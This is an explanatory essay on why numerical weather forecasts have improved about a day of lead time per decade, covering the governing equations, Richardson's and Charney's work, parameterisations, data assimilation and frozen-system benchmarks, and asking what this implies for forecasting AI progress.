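# Fixed governing equations and the steady gains of weather forecasting: what they imply for forecasts of AI progress

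## The argument from weather forecasting to forecasts of AI progress

Weather forecasts have grown steadily more accurate for more than forty years. One explanation is that the atmosphere obeys known physical laws that never change and are unaffected by anyone's predictions. People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have no such laws. It is reasonable to suspect that they will therefore never improve the way meteorologists have, but the argument has several steps, and some are much weaker than others.

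A forecast of AI progress is a prediction about how capable AI systems will become, how quickly, or with what effects, such as the year they will be able to do AI research without human help. It is different from a forecast made by an AI system. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that leads the world's weather centres on most measures, now runs a neural network that predicts the weather, but this network is relevant to the argument only as a test of how much weather forecasting needs the governing equations.

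### Tomorrow's weather as a calculation

Meteorologists treat the weather as an initial-value problem, which means calculating a system's later state from its current state and the rule by which it changes. For example, anyone who knows a thrown ball's position and velocity, and how gravity acts on it, can calculate where it will land.

For the atmosphere, let *x* stand for the wind, pressure, density and temperature at every point. The laws of physics supply a function *F* that turns the present state into a rate of change:

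d*x*/d*t* = *F*(*x*)

A computer starts from an estimate of the current *x*, uses *F* to calculate how *x* will change over the next few minutes, adds that change to *x*, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. Lynch (2010), in *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, traces the scheme to the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes, who divided it into a diagnostic step (find the present state from observations) and a prognostic step (apply the laws of motion to it). *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet) reports that by 2015 weather centres were solving the equations every day at about half a billion points per time step.

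Either step can go wrong. Measurements can't cover the whole atmosphere, and some are misreported. Farnam Street's *What makes predictions succeed or fail* repeats the statistician Nate Silver's story of careless forecasters who sent in a reading of 50 degrees as 500. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, even tiny errors in the starting state grow as the calculation runs, and after some days they swamp the forecast. Weather centres therefore run an ensemble, a batch of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts stay close together, forecasters can be more confident in the result.

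### Forecast skill and the record

Forecast skill is accuracy measured against a simple baseline, such as the long-term average for the date. A forecaster who says only that January will be cold shows no skill, because that is already clear from the average.

The standard test uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. That height is usually a little over five kilometres, and its ridges and troughs show the large-scale flow that steers weather systems. Meteorologists subtract the long-term average height from the forecast height at each point on the map, do the same for the height that actually occurred, and correlate the two sets of departures. In its simplest form the score is

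ACC = Σ(*f* − *c*)(*a* − *c*) / √[Σ(*f* − *c*)² · Σ(*a* − *c*)²]

where *f* is the forecast height, *a* the actual height, *c* the long-term average, and ACC stands for anomaly correlation coefficient. A perfect forecast scores 100% and a worthless one scores around zero. Bauer and colleagues count anything above 60% as useful and anything above 80% as highly accurate. The score rewards getting the pattern right and is blind to its size: a forecast with every ridge and trough in the right place, but each twice as strong as the real one, would still get 100%. That is one reason for meteorologists to track the average size of the error as well.

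Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, so progress can be measured by how many more days ahead they reach at the same accuracy. Bauer and colleagues found that at ranges of three to ten days, forecasts had gained about one day of lead time per decade, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as good as the five-day forecast of 2005. Lynch gives the same rate for the thirty years to 2010. Forecasts of events the public cares about, such as hurricanes, have improved too. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, excerpts a magazine article by Silver, which reports that the average miss of hurricane forecasts made three days before landfall shrank from 350 miles to about 100 in twenty-five years.

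Forecasts have kept improving since then, though not on every measure. One of ECMWF's headline scores is the lead time at which the correlation for its main single forecast drops to 80%. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found this score high but saw no clear sign of recent improvement. They attribute this to year-to-year swings in the weather, which hide small gains, and add that single forecasts have improved less than ensembles. Results at the 60% threshold look similar. Lynch put the crossing point at around day 8 in 2010, and ECMWF's guide for forecast users, with data from 2023–24, puts it at day 8 or 9 for a single forecast and around day 10 for the ensemble average. A gain of one day per decade would have moved the single forecast a little past day 9. These figures are too rounded to establish a slowdown.

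Other measures look better. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues report that the typical six-day error reached its lowest level yet in both hemispheres, and that it fell in the northern hemisphere even though the weather there had become more changeable. Because some years are easier to forecast than others, ECMWF also compares its forecasts with a second set that it produces from ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model). By this comparison, the five-day ensemble forecast's score reached a new high after an upgrade in November 2024. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, say the upgrade brought the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores of any single upgrade since 2011.

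The neural networks are more accurate still. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), their errors in forecasts several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based system. For single forecasts, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues measured a lead of about a third of a day, or roughly three years of progress at the historical rate.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument from this record to AI runs as follows.

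1. Scientists know the equations that govern the atmosphere.
2. Those equations do not change.
3. A weather forecast has no effect on the weather.
4. An improvement in weather forecasting therefore keeps its value, and later improvements add to it.
5. AI progress has no agreed equations, its regularities may change when methods change, and people who read forecasts about AI can act on them.
6. Skill at forecasting AI progress therefore cannot accumulate.

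The argument relies on three properties of the atmosphere, which the equation above helps to distinguish. The law is *known* if forecasters can write down *F*. It is *fixed* if *F* will be the same in 2050 as it was in 1950. It is *unresponsive* if *F* does not depend on the forecast. A law can have one of these properties without the others. The law of gravity was fixed long before anyone knew it. A tax code is fully known, but legislatures change it every year. Traffic can respond to a forecast, since enough drivers may take another road to prevent a jam that the radio predicted.

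Step 5 therefore makes three claims about AI, and they are not equally secure. It is hard to dispute that AI has no agreed equations. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes two common ways of forecasting AI. One extrapolates from past capabilities, and the other reasons from first principles, using evidence such as the resources of the human brain and the supply of training data. Meteorologists do not disagree in this way about where to begin. The claim that AI's regularities change with its methods is much more open to dispute, since a trend could survive a change of method. As for responsiveness, people can obviously react to a forecast about AI, but whether they react enough to make it wrong is an empirical question.

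The argument also has a logical gap. According to step 4, the three properties are *sufficient* for steady gains, but step 6 follows only if at least one of the properties that AI progress lacks is *necessary* for such gains. Both claims have problems.

The three properties at most make steady gains possible, because forecasters also need observations and computing power. By about 1890, on Lynch's account, physicists had the full set of principles that govern the flow of the atmosphere. These laws were known, fixed and unresponsive, yet forecasts barely improved for the next sixty years. Bjerknes saw no way to put the two-step plan into practice. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out how to do the calculation, and in 1922 he called the idea of computing faster than the weather advances "a dream". The first computer forecasts, around 1950, covered 24 hours and took about 24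 hours to run. The later gains came from a network of weather balloons, better numerical methods and, above all, the computer.

Earthquake forecasting also shows that fixed physical laws aren't enough to produce good forecasts. The physics of rock is as fixed as the physics of air, and predictions don't affect fault lines. Yet in the article that Curry excerpts, Silver describes earthquake forecasters who kept predicting disasters that never came and missed the one that struck Japan in 2011.

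It also seems doubtful that forecasters need known equations to make steady gains. *The Signal and the Noise* (Silver 2012) describes how forecasts of baseball players' performance improved without anything resembling a law of motion. The baseball writer Bill James studied the statistics of thousands of players and found that the typical player peaks at twenty-seven. Another analyst, Gary Huckabay, looked for patterns in how players deviated from the average aging curve. Silver borrowed from both to build a forecasting system called PECOTA, and by about 2009 rivals who had borrowed from PECOTA were sometimes beating it. Improvements thus accumulated as forecasters built on earlier work. But baseball is a favorable case, because it has some 140 years of careful records, cause and effect are easy to sort out, and its rules and players' bodies change slowly. It shows that forecasters can do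 without equations when the underlying regularities are stable, but not whether they can when those regularities change.

The six steps leave out another advantage of weather forecasting, which is fast feedback. Bauer and colleagues point out that forecasters check their work every day, all over the world, so they know exactly where they failed and can test whether a change helps. Curry, a climate scientist, calls this daily testing invaluable. If fast feedback explains much of the improvement in weather forecasts, then part of the AI forecaster's problem is that the answers take years to arrive. This handicap is less fundamental than having no laws, and asking more short-range questions would reduce it.

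### Versions of the argument in print

Parts of the argument are easier to find in print than the whole. Silver compared weather forecasting favourably with economics and seismology, but gave a different explanation for its success, which is that weather forecasters "long ago […] came to accept the imperfections in their knowledge." On this view, the lesson for other fields is humility about uncertainty, which any field can learn. Silver also credited the physics, and held that simulating the atmosphere works much better than purely statistical methods. That was a fair judgement in 2012, but neural networks have since made it out of date.

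Silver was also wary of assuming that human affairs follow laws like those of physics. On the Princeton Election Consortium's website, a Princeton neuroscientist complained that Silver's book left prediction "a bit divorced from physical law". A reader replied with a passage in which Silver criticises people who treat politics as if it had fundamental laws that forecasters could discover.

The third property, unresponsiveness, comes up in a review of the same book. Slate (2012) defended economists on the grounds that financial crises are especially hard to predict, since a crisis that people could reliably foresee would not happen. The writer Saffron Huang went further after the publication of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. In a post in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang called the search for accurate predictions of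 AI "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Huang's objection is to making such forecasts at all, even if they are good.

*Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, comes closest to applying the first premise directly to AI. Dynomight argues that simulation beats intuition when a system follows "some well-understood rule-set" whose consequences are too complex to work out by eye. This is true of the climate but not of the number of countries with nuclear weapons, because a simulation of that would have to include most of world politics. Dynomight puts AI closer to the second case, and complains that one of the main forecasts behind *AI 2027* basically extends a single rising line, the length of task that AI systems can complete, without modelling the money, computing power and ideas that drive it. But the conclusion is about which method to use,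 and Dynomight still forecasts AI, by drawing fifty plausible curves by hand and counting how many cross a given threshold by a given year. The post doesn't imply that such forecasts cannot improve.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the fullest list of difficulties. Sempere writes from experience as a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety. The right-hand column below shows whether each hurdle is related to the three properties.

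| Sempere's hurdle | Example | Does it depend on the three properties? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow feedback on long-range questions | "Predict no change" scores well for years, then fails badly | No |
| Questions with no link to decisions | A tournament asks how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030 | No |
| Vague concepts | At least five definitions of "human-level" AI are in use | Partly: agreed equations would bring defined quantities with them |
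| Answers that come too late | A forecast of high risk prompts people to reduce the risk | Partly: this is responsiveness |
| Missing data | Surveys of AI researchers are irregular | No |
| The truth may be a hypothesis nobody has considered | Most observers failed to foresee large language models | Yes: the law is unknown, and may not be fixed |
| Limits of forecasting as a genre | Forecasters are mostly hobbyists, and scoring rules discourage them from sharing what they know | No |

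Most of these hurdles would remain even if AI progress followed a fixed law, and money would reduce several of them by buying better data and full-time forecasters. The exception is the sixth, which Sempere takes seriously. Someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability will still go wrong if they never considered the true explanation, and Sempere suspects that this is likely with AI. In the post, Sempere contrasts AI with weather, where predictions are "meaningfully improving". Sempere attributes this to people caring enough about the weather to devote supercomputers and PhD students to it, not to the constancy of physics.

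Sempere does not think that AI forecasters should give up, and rates forecasting as no worse than most of the alternatives, including books, think-tank reports and deference to prominent intellectuals. Sempere also warns against falling back on scenario planning, which may assume even more about how events will unfold and gives its users no way to notice that all their scenarios are wrong.

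## The equations of the atmosphere and the parts of a weather model that do change

The function *F* in a working weather model has many parts. Some are nineteenth-century physics that will never need revision, while others are rough formulas that meteorologists still rewrite every year or two. The first two steps of the argument, that scientists know the equations of the atmosphere and that these never change, incorrectly assume that the model is a single law.

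### Seven unknowns and seven equations

Seven numbers describe the air at any one point: its speed eastward, northward and upward, its pressure, density and temperature, and its share of water vapour. Vannitsem (2017), in *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*, gives the standard equations that connect them. With friction condensed into a single term **D**, they are:

- Momentum: d**v**/d*t* = −2**Ω** × **v** − ∇Φ − (1/*ρ*)∇*p* + **D**
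- Mass: (1/*ρ*) d*ρ*/d*t* = −∇·**v**
- Heat: *c*ₚ d*T*/d*t* − (1/*ρ*) d*p*/d*t* = *Q*
- Gas law: *p* = *ρRT*
- Water vapour: d*q*/d*t* = *E* − *C*

Here d/d*t* means the rate of change in a parcel of air as it moves. The momentum equation is Newton's second law for a kilogram of air on a spinning planet. The wind **v** accelerates from high pressure *p* towards low, gravity pulls the air down, and the Earth's rotation **Ω** deflects it sideways (the Coriolis effect). Φ is the energy needed to lift a kilogram of air to its height. In the mass equation, ∇·**v** is the rate at which air spreads apart, so the density *ρ* falls wherever the wind diverges.

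The heat equation is the first law of thermodynamics. *Q* is the heat that each kilogram of air gains per second from sunlight, infrared radiation, condensing water and contact with the ground. That heat raises the temperature *T* or goes into expansion. *c*ₚ is the heat capacity of air. If *Q* is zero and the pressure drops, *T* drops too, which is why rising air cools. In the gas law, *R* is a constant for air. In the last equation, the water vapour share *q* grows with evaporation *E* and shrinks with condensation *C*.

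The momentum line is three equations, one for each component of the wind, which brings the total to seven. Dry air needs only six. As *The primitive equations of the atmosphere in presence of vapor saturation* (2014) notes, the other laws already form a complete system without moisture, which adds one unknown and one equation. The number of equations has to match the number of unknowns because, with too few equations, today's weather would be consistent with many different outcomes tomorrow.

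In his 1904 paper, which appeared in Spanish as *El problema de la predicción del tiempo* (2000), Bjerknes argued that meteorologists would know enough about the physical laws to forecast the weather once they could write as many independent equations as there were unknowns. He counted seven of each. The total was right, but he listed the second law of thermodynamics where he needed the conservation of water, as Lynch (2007) points out in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*. He repeated the mistake years later in a lecture at Leipzig, which suggests that he had never tried to turn the plan into a detailed procedure. Richardson was the first to write down the complete system.

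Bjerknes recognized that the equations do not supply the values of **D**, *Q*, *E* and *C*. He warned that friction coefficients from the laboratory would be no use, because forecasters deal with the average motion of huge masses of air and would need measurements of how such masses slow down. Estimates of heating and evaporation would be very uncertain at first. He expected forecasters to correct these constants gradually by comparing predictions with observations, so even the original plan for forecasting by physical law included fitted numbers.

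### Richardson's forecast

Richardson joined the British Meteorological Office in 1913 and published his method in 1922. By then the Office's forecasters kept an index of old weather maps. They looked for a past day that resembled the present one and assumed that the weather would develop in the same way again. Richardson doubted that any day's weather ever repeats closely enough, and later mathematics supports him. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, show that the record needed to find a good match grows roughly as (1/*ε*)^*D*, where *ε* is the precision required and *D* is the number of independent ways in which the system can vary. At 5% precision and with *D* = 7, that is 20⁷ days, or about 3.5 million years of daily maps. They put the atmosphere's *D* in the thousands. (Neural networks also learn from past weather, but they do not need to find a matching day.)

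Richardson instead solved the equations by hand. He divided the globe into columns 200 kilometres from north to south and three degrees of longitude from east to west, and cut each into five layers. He then calculated the changes in two columns over central Europe from observations made on 20 May 1910. He did the arithmetic with a slide rule on 23 printed forms while serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War. The work probably took about two years.

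The calculation gave a rise in surface pressure of 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours at a point near Munich, where the measured pressure had barely changed. The calculated rise was about a seventh of normal surface pressure.

Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out of it. This difference is small compared with either flow. By the mass equation, an excess inflow of about 1.3 metres per second, averaged over the depth of a column 200 kilometres wide, is enough to produce Richardson's 145 hPa. Small errors in the measured winds can easily add up to that. Lynch (2004), in *Richardson's Forecast*, notes that Max Margules had shown in 1904, the year of Bjerknes's paper, that any attempt to predict pressure from the mass equation would fail.

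In the real atmosphere an imbalance like this does not last, because the surplus air surges out again in gravity waves, which are fast ripples like waves on the sea. *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, a chapter by Lynch that takes its title from Richardson's 1922 book, compares Richardson's mistake to a bad forecast of the tide. Someone on the shore who sees a wave lift the water at one metre per second, and assumes that this will continue for six hours, will predict a tide some 20 kilometres high. Richardson's forecast was absurd because he multiplied his rate of pressure change, about 0.7 pascals per second, by six hours. The rate itself was possible, and meteorologists have recorded nearly twice that for a few minutes in a violent local storm.

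Lynch tested this explanation by rebuilding the forecast on a computer, using Richardson's grid and equations and omitting only minor physical processes. The program produced a rise of 145.4 hPa from the original data, against Richardson's 145.1, so the hand arithmetic was sound. Lynch then passed the starting data through a digital filter, which removes rapid oscillations, and ran the same program again. This time it produced a fall of 0.9 hPa in six hours, which agrees well with the barometer readings.

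Richardson had been close to the answer. He described the result as "a fairly correct deduction from a somewhat unnatural initial distribution", blamed the winds, and devoted three pages of his book to smoothing the data. But he never mentioned the fast waves. F. J. W. Whipple, a reviewer at the Meteorological Office, suspected them, but hardly anyone followed this up, and the method went unused for decades.

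### Charney's simpler equations

Filtering the data was one of three possible remedies. Another was to take time steps short enough to follow even the fastest waves. In 1928 the mathematicians Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy published a limit on the step length, which is roughly the time the fastest wave takes to cross one grid square. For waves moving at 300 metres per second over a 200-kilometre grid, the limit is about eleven minutes, whereas Richardson had used a step of three hours. With many short steps, his forecast would have been noisy but reasonable on average, and it would have taken far too long to calculate by hand.

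Jule Charney, who led the meteorology group at Princeton from 1948, found the third remedy, which was to change the equations so that they no longer had gravity waves among their solutions. Charney compared the sizes of the terms for the large weather systems of the middle latitudes. The key ratio is the Rossby number,

*Ro* = *U* / (*fL*)

where *U* is a typical wind speed, *L* the width of a weather system and *f* the local effect of the Earth's rotation. With winds of 10 metres per second, a width of 1,000 kilometres and *f* near 0.0001 per second, *Ro* is about 0.1. The air's acceleration is then only a tenth as large as the Coriolis effect, which means that the Coriolis effect and the pressure force nearly cancel. Charney used this near-balance to remove the fast waves and keep the slow motions that make up the weather.

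The simplest version, for horizontal flow at a single level, is one line:

d(*ζ* + *f*)/d*t* = 0

Here *ζ* is the spin of the air relative to the ground. The sum stays constant as the air moves, so air that drifts north, where *f* is larger, must lose some of its own spin, and this bends its path back towards the south. Temperature, humidity and sunshine no longer appear in the equation. Theorists had used it before, but Lynch says nobody seriously believed that it could give accurate numbers. In April 1950 Charney's group used it for the first computer forecasts, on a machine that broke down several times during the run, according to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*. The four one-day forecasts reasonably resembled the large-scale flow that had occurred.

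Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) argue in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* that Richardson's equations failed because they were "too accurate", and that forecasters needed "effective equations", which describe only the slow motions that matter. They maintain that these are more than approximations of the original equations.

That goes somewhat too far. Richardson's equations already contained a simplification, the hydrostatic assumption that the weight of the air exactly balances the upward push of pressure, and Lynch got a sensible forecast from them by changing only the data. Charney's simplified equations also proved temporary. Bauer and colleagues date the return to the full set of equations to the 1970s, when supercomputers became fast enough, and Lynch reports that meteorologists no longer consider Charney's accurate enough for forecasting. Most modern models filter the starting data and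 then use a numerical method that artificially slows the fast waves, so that longer time steps are safe.

Hosni and Vulpiani are more convincing when they call the choice of a level of description "a sort of art", with no fixed procedure. A forecaster cannot tell from the full equations alone which of their solutions to ignore. Charney had to know from observation what weather systems look like, how large they are and how slowly they move. The Viennese meteorologist Felix Exner had already shown in 1908 how useful a good simplification could be. He assumed a balance between wind and pressure and a constant supply of heat, and obtained a realistic forecast of the pressure change for one winter night in 1895. His method was too crude for general use, but its forecast for that night was better than the one Richardson later made with nearly everything included.

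The known equations were useful to Charney mainly because he could simplify them, and later meteorologists could restore what he had removed. Someone who finds a simple relation that predicts AI progress has no fuller set of equations to check it against, and so no comparable way to find out what the relation leaves out or when it will fail.

### A fitted number at work

Even the full equations are solved on a grid, and the grid points of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts are about nine kilometres apart. Many clouds are smaller than that, and gusts of wind are far smaller. They obey the same physical laws, but the grid is too coarse to represent them individually. Modellers therefore estimate their combined effect from the large-scale values that the model calculates, using a simplified, partly fitted formula called a parameterisation. According to *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction*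 (Erfani, 2026), these formulas enter the equations in the terms for friction, heating, evaporation and condensation, the same terms that Bjerknes had marked as uncertain.

The warming of air by the sea is a simple example. Models commonly calculate the heat that passes through each square metre of the surface as

*H* = *ρ* × *c*ₚ × *C*ₕ × *U* × (*T*ₛ − *T*ₐ)

where *U* is the wind speed near the surface, *T*ₛ the temperature of the sea, *T*ₐ that of the air, and *C*ₕ a number without units, the transfer coefficient. The table gives typical values for a breezy day over slightly warm water. The heat capacity is the figure in *Massively parallel solvers for elliptic PDEs in Numerical Weather- and Climate Prediction* (2013).

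| Factor | Value | Law or fitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Air density, *ρ* | 1.2 kg per cubic metre | Law: follows from pressure and temperature by the gas law |
| Heat capacity, *c*ₚ | 1,006 joules per kg per degree | Measured property of air, the same everywhere |
| Transfer coefficient, *C*ₕ | 0.001 | Fitted to measurements |
| Wind speed, *U* | 10 metres per second | Neither: part of the current state |
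| Temperature difference, *T*ₛ − *T*ₐ | 2 degrees | Neither: part of the current state |

The product is about 24 watts per square metre. If all of that heat stayed in the lowest kilometre of air, it would warm the air by about 1.7 degrees a day. A coefficient 20% higher would raise the warming to about 2.1 degrees. An error of a third of a degree per day across an ocean matters to a forecast, and no law of physics determines which coefficient is right.

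The form of the equation is also partly a choice. Conservation of energy guarantees that the heat leaving the sea surface goes somewhere, but the assumption that the flow is proportional to wind speed is an idealisation of turbulence, and *C*ₕ accounts for whatever the idealisation misses. Documentation from CNRM, the research centre of the French weather service, describes two sea-surface schemes based on the same 1996 formula. One was improved with new expressions for how the coefficients vary with wind speed, while the density and heat capacity needed no such work.

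Parameterisations differ in how much physics they contain. Bauer and colleagues explain that formulas for radiation stay close to the underlying small-scale physics, so models with coarse and fine grids can use similar ones. Deep convection, the rising air in thunderstorms, fills only a small fraction of a grid square. The formulas for it are more heavily simplified and depend on grid size, so a model with a finer grid can need a different formula for the same storm.

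### Laws, approximations and outside conditions

The equation d*x*/d*t* = *F*(*x*) can now be written in a form closer to what a computer solves:

d*x*/d*t* = *L*(*x*, *b*) + *P*(*x*, *b*; *θ*)

*L* contains the terms that come directly from the laws. *P* contains the parameterisations, and *θ* stands for their fitted numbers, such as *C*ₕ. *b* stands for conditions the model takes as given, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the position of forests and cities. The division is imperfect, but it separates three things that the phrase "fixed equations" combines.

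The claim of a fixed foundation is true for the laws behind *L*. The gas law, for example, will be the same in 2050. Modellers do change how a computer solves these equations. *A new dynamical core of the Global Environmental Multiscale (GEM) model* (2019) describes a new version of the core of Canada's weather model, with levels defined by height. The new core still starts from the classical equations of fluid motion and keeps a traditional simplification that treats the atmosphere as a thin shell.

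The claim is false for the approximations in *P*. A slide presentation by ECMWF (2025) lists repeated changes to the model's treatment of clouds and rain in versions since 2021, along with a new snow scheme. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) describes "fundamental changes" to the convection scheme in the version released that month. Showers that form over the sea now travel further inland in the model. Flemming (2026) reports revised formulas for vertical mixing and for the drag from gravity waves in the stratosphere, and a new scheme for glaciers.

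Such revisions can make other work obsolete. An ECMWF correction system, ecPoint, turns the forecast for a whole grid square into estimates of rainfall at specific places. Its rules reflect the errors of a particular model version, so staff recalibrate them for each new version, which matters most when the changes affect rain. Meteorologists therefore lose some accumulated knowledge when their methods change, even though the physical laws stay the same. However, they can choose when to switch, and can test the new version against the old one first.

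The outside conditions, *b*, do drift. Carbon dioxide increases every year, sea ice retreats, and farmers and builders alter the land. Vannitsem rightly separates errors in these conditions from errors in the model. A model can represent perfectly how carbon dioxide absorbs heat and still give a wrong forecast if it has the wrong amount of carbon dioxide. The drift is negligible for a ten-day forecast, since the carbon dioxide concentration grows by less than one percent a year. Over decades it adds up, but forecasters can measure the new values and put them in the model, as ECMWF did when it updated its maps of the land surface in 2024.

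They can also move something out of *b* and into *x* by calculating it instead of taking it as given. Ocean and ice models do this for sea ice, and *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes a new model of this kind for the 2026 version of ECMWF's system. This helps only with conditions whose behaviour scientists understand well enough to model, and nobody has an equation for next century's emissions.

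That is less of a problem for tomorrow's forecast than for a climate projection. Erfani describes the usual distinction, that a weather forecast depends mainly on the starting state and a climate projection mainly on outside conditions. Both use the same governing equations, but a projection for 2100 also needs an assumption about how much fossil fuel people will burn, and it depends on formulas fitted to the past climate still holding. Neural networks trained on past weather have this second problem more severely, because they have no separate *L* to rely on.

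## How gains add up when the law stays the same

Meteorologists rewrite parts of their models every year or two, and the range of forecasts has grown by about a day per decade, so most of the changes must add to earlier gains. One reason is that the same physical laws governed the atmosphere in 1985 as today. Developers can therefore test a new version of a model on old weather and, if it forecasts better, expect the improvement to last.

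### Old weather as a test

A storm that hit the eastern United States in November 1950 became an early test for computer forecasting, and the results were disappointing. The storm was still as good a test decades later. *The Norm Phillips Symposium* recounts how the meteorologist Norman Phillips used a 1990s model's forecasts of it to show how far the field had come.

Weather centres make such comparisons routinely. Before ECMWF adopts a new version of its forecasting system, its staff run it alongside the current one on the same dates and compare the errors. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001), in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, used these trials to check whether gains add up. For the changes ECMWF made between November 1997 and November 2000, they calculated what the error of its one-day forecasts would have been if each change had helped as much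 in daily use as in its trial. The calculated errors closely matched the real ones. Over four years, the typical error in the 500 hPa height fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the northern hemisphere and from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the southern. For comparison, a weather balloon's measurement of that height is typically off by about 10 metres.

Several things could have prevented the match. Two changes can remove the same error, which makes their joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The weather during a trial can be unusual. A gain in one-day forecasts also does not always carry over to longer forecasts. Earlier work by Simmons found that between 1981 and 1994 ECMWF's forecasts improved a great deal for the first few days but less than expected after that, because the better model also amplified small errors faster.

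Gains also spread between centres, because they all forecast the same atmosphere. The centres exchange their scores every month through the World Meteorological Organization. In the late 1990s, ECMWF and the British and American centres began to feed raw satellite measurements into their models, and all three improved sharply in the southern hemisphere. Simmons and Hollingsworth report that by 2001 the British errors there were much smaller than ECMWF's had been four years earlier.

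Forecasters should test any new method for predicting AI progress on the years from 2012 to 2020. But a method that does well on those years can be expected to work for 2030 only if money, data and computing power still produce abilities in roughly the same way, and the test cannot establish that.

### Finding the source of an error

A forecast can fail because it started from the wrong state, because the model's formulas are inaccurate, or because its grid is too coarse. Developers can test these causes one at a time by giving two versions of a model the same starting state, giving one version two different starting states, or halving the grid spacing and changing nothing else. Every run covers the same weather, so any difference in the error comes from that change.

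They also use a simple equation for the growth of errors, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1982 and others extended. Its usual form is

d*E*/d*t* = (*αE* + *S*)(1 − *E*/*E*∞)

where *E* is the typical error, *α* the rate at which chaos multiplies an error that already exists, and *S* the new error that the model's own faults add each day. The last factor slows the growth as *E* approaches *E*∞, the error of a forecast no better than a map picked at random for the season. Suppose that *E* is 10 metres, *α* is 0.4 per day and *S* is 2 metres per day. At first, chaos then adds about 4 metres a day and the model about 2. By fitting the curve to many forecasts, researchers can estimate how much of the trouble lies in the starting state and how much in the model. This gets harder further ahead. Rodwell (2014), in *Diagnostics of the Forecast System*, a training course for forecasters,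 warns that model error is difficult to disentangle by day six.

A better model also produces a better starting state, so one improvement can pay off twice. Since no centre has measurements everywhere, it takes a short forecast from its previous starting state and corrects it with new observations, a process called data assimilation. For a single temperature, the best blend of the two is

*x* = *x*_f + *K*(*y* − *x*_f), with *K* = *σ*_f² / (*σ*_f² + *σ*_y²)

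where *x*_f is the short forecast, *y* the observation, and *σ*_f and *σ*_y their typical errors. If both errors are 1 degree and independent of each other, the blend has an error of about 0.7 degrees. If a better model halves the error of the short forecast, the error of the blend falls to about 0.45, even though the thermometer is the same. The next forecast then starts from this better state.

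Real systems do this for millions of values at once. In November 1997 ECMWF introduced 4D-Var, a method that adjusts the starting state until a short run of the model fits several hours of observations as closely as possible. Simmons and Hollingsworth date the rapid gains of the following years from that change.

A correction to a weather model stays correct, but it can lower the model's scores at first, because errors can offset each other. If a model has too many clouds but also lets too much sunlight through each one, its temperatures may be about right. A developer who fixes only the number of clouds will make the temperatures less accurate. The fix will improve the forecasts once someone corrects the other error too.

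### Freezing the forecasting system

ECMWF's forecasts score better than they did in 2001, but part of the gain could come from more observations or from weather that was easier to predict. To measure that part, researchers run one fixed version of the forecasting system on many years of observations. The software stays the same, so any change in the forecasts' accuracy must come from the observations or the weather.

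ERA-Interim, an ECMWF reanalysis, uses a 2006 version of the centre's model throughout. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, 2013) compares six-day forecasts from ERA-Interim for the northern hemisphere with those ECMWF issued at the time. From 2001, the frozen system's anomaly correlation rose by about 1.5 percentage points per decade, most likely because observations improved. The issued forecasts gained about 7.5 points per decade. On these figures, better observations account for about a fifth of the improvement, and changes to the forecasting system account for the rest.

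The comparison also cleared up a puzzle. From the end of 2009 the issued forecasts' score stayed flat for more than three years, although in trials each new version had beaten the one before. Thorpe explains that the score depends partly on how unusual the weather is:

ACC ≈ 1 − RMSE² / (2 × ACT²)

RMSE is the typical size of the forecast error, and ACT is the typical size of the weather's real departures from the long-term average. With an error of 53 metres and departures of 94 metres, which were typical values at the time, the score is about 84%. If the departures grow to 100 metres and the error stays the same, the score rises to 86% without any improvement in forecasting. The winters of 2009–10 and 2010–11 had exceptionally large departures, which inflated the scores at the start of the flat period. The frozen system's scores were also unusually high in those winters and then fell back,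 while the issued forecasts' lead over it kept growing. This showed that forecasting was still improving, which would have been much harder to establish without the frozen system.

The split of one-fifth to four-fifths is approximate. Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach point out in *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring* that a system from 2006 cannot use every instrument that came later. New observations are therefore worth more to an up-to-date system than the 1.5 points suggest, and the extra value is counted in the system's share. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, reached a similar ranking by combining the frozen forecasts with the error-growth equation. Improvements to the model contributed most, better starting states contributed a lot around 2000, and the growing number of observations contributed less. They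 caution that all the ERA-Interim forecasts come from the satellite era, and that they looked only at the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics.

A frozen system also becomes a less useful benchmark as the current system becomes less like it. ECMWF has since replaced ERA-Interim with ERA5, which uses a 2016 version of the model. For five-day temperature forecasts, Haiden and colleagues found that ERA5 captured 88% of the day-to-day variation in the current system's errors, compared with 80% for ERA-Interim.

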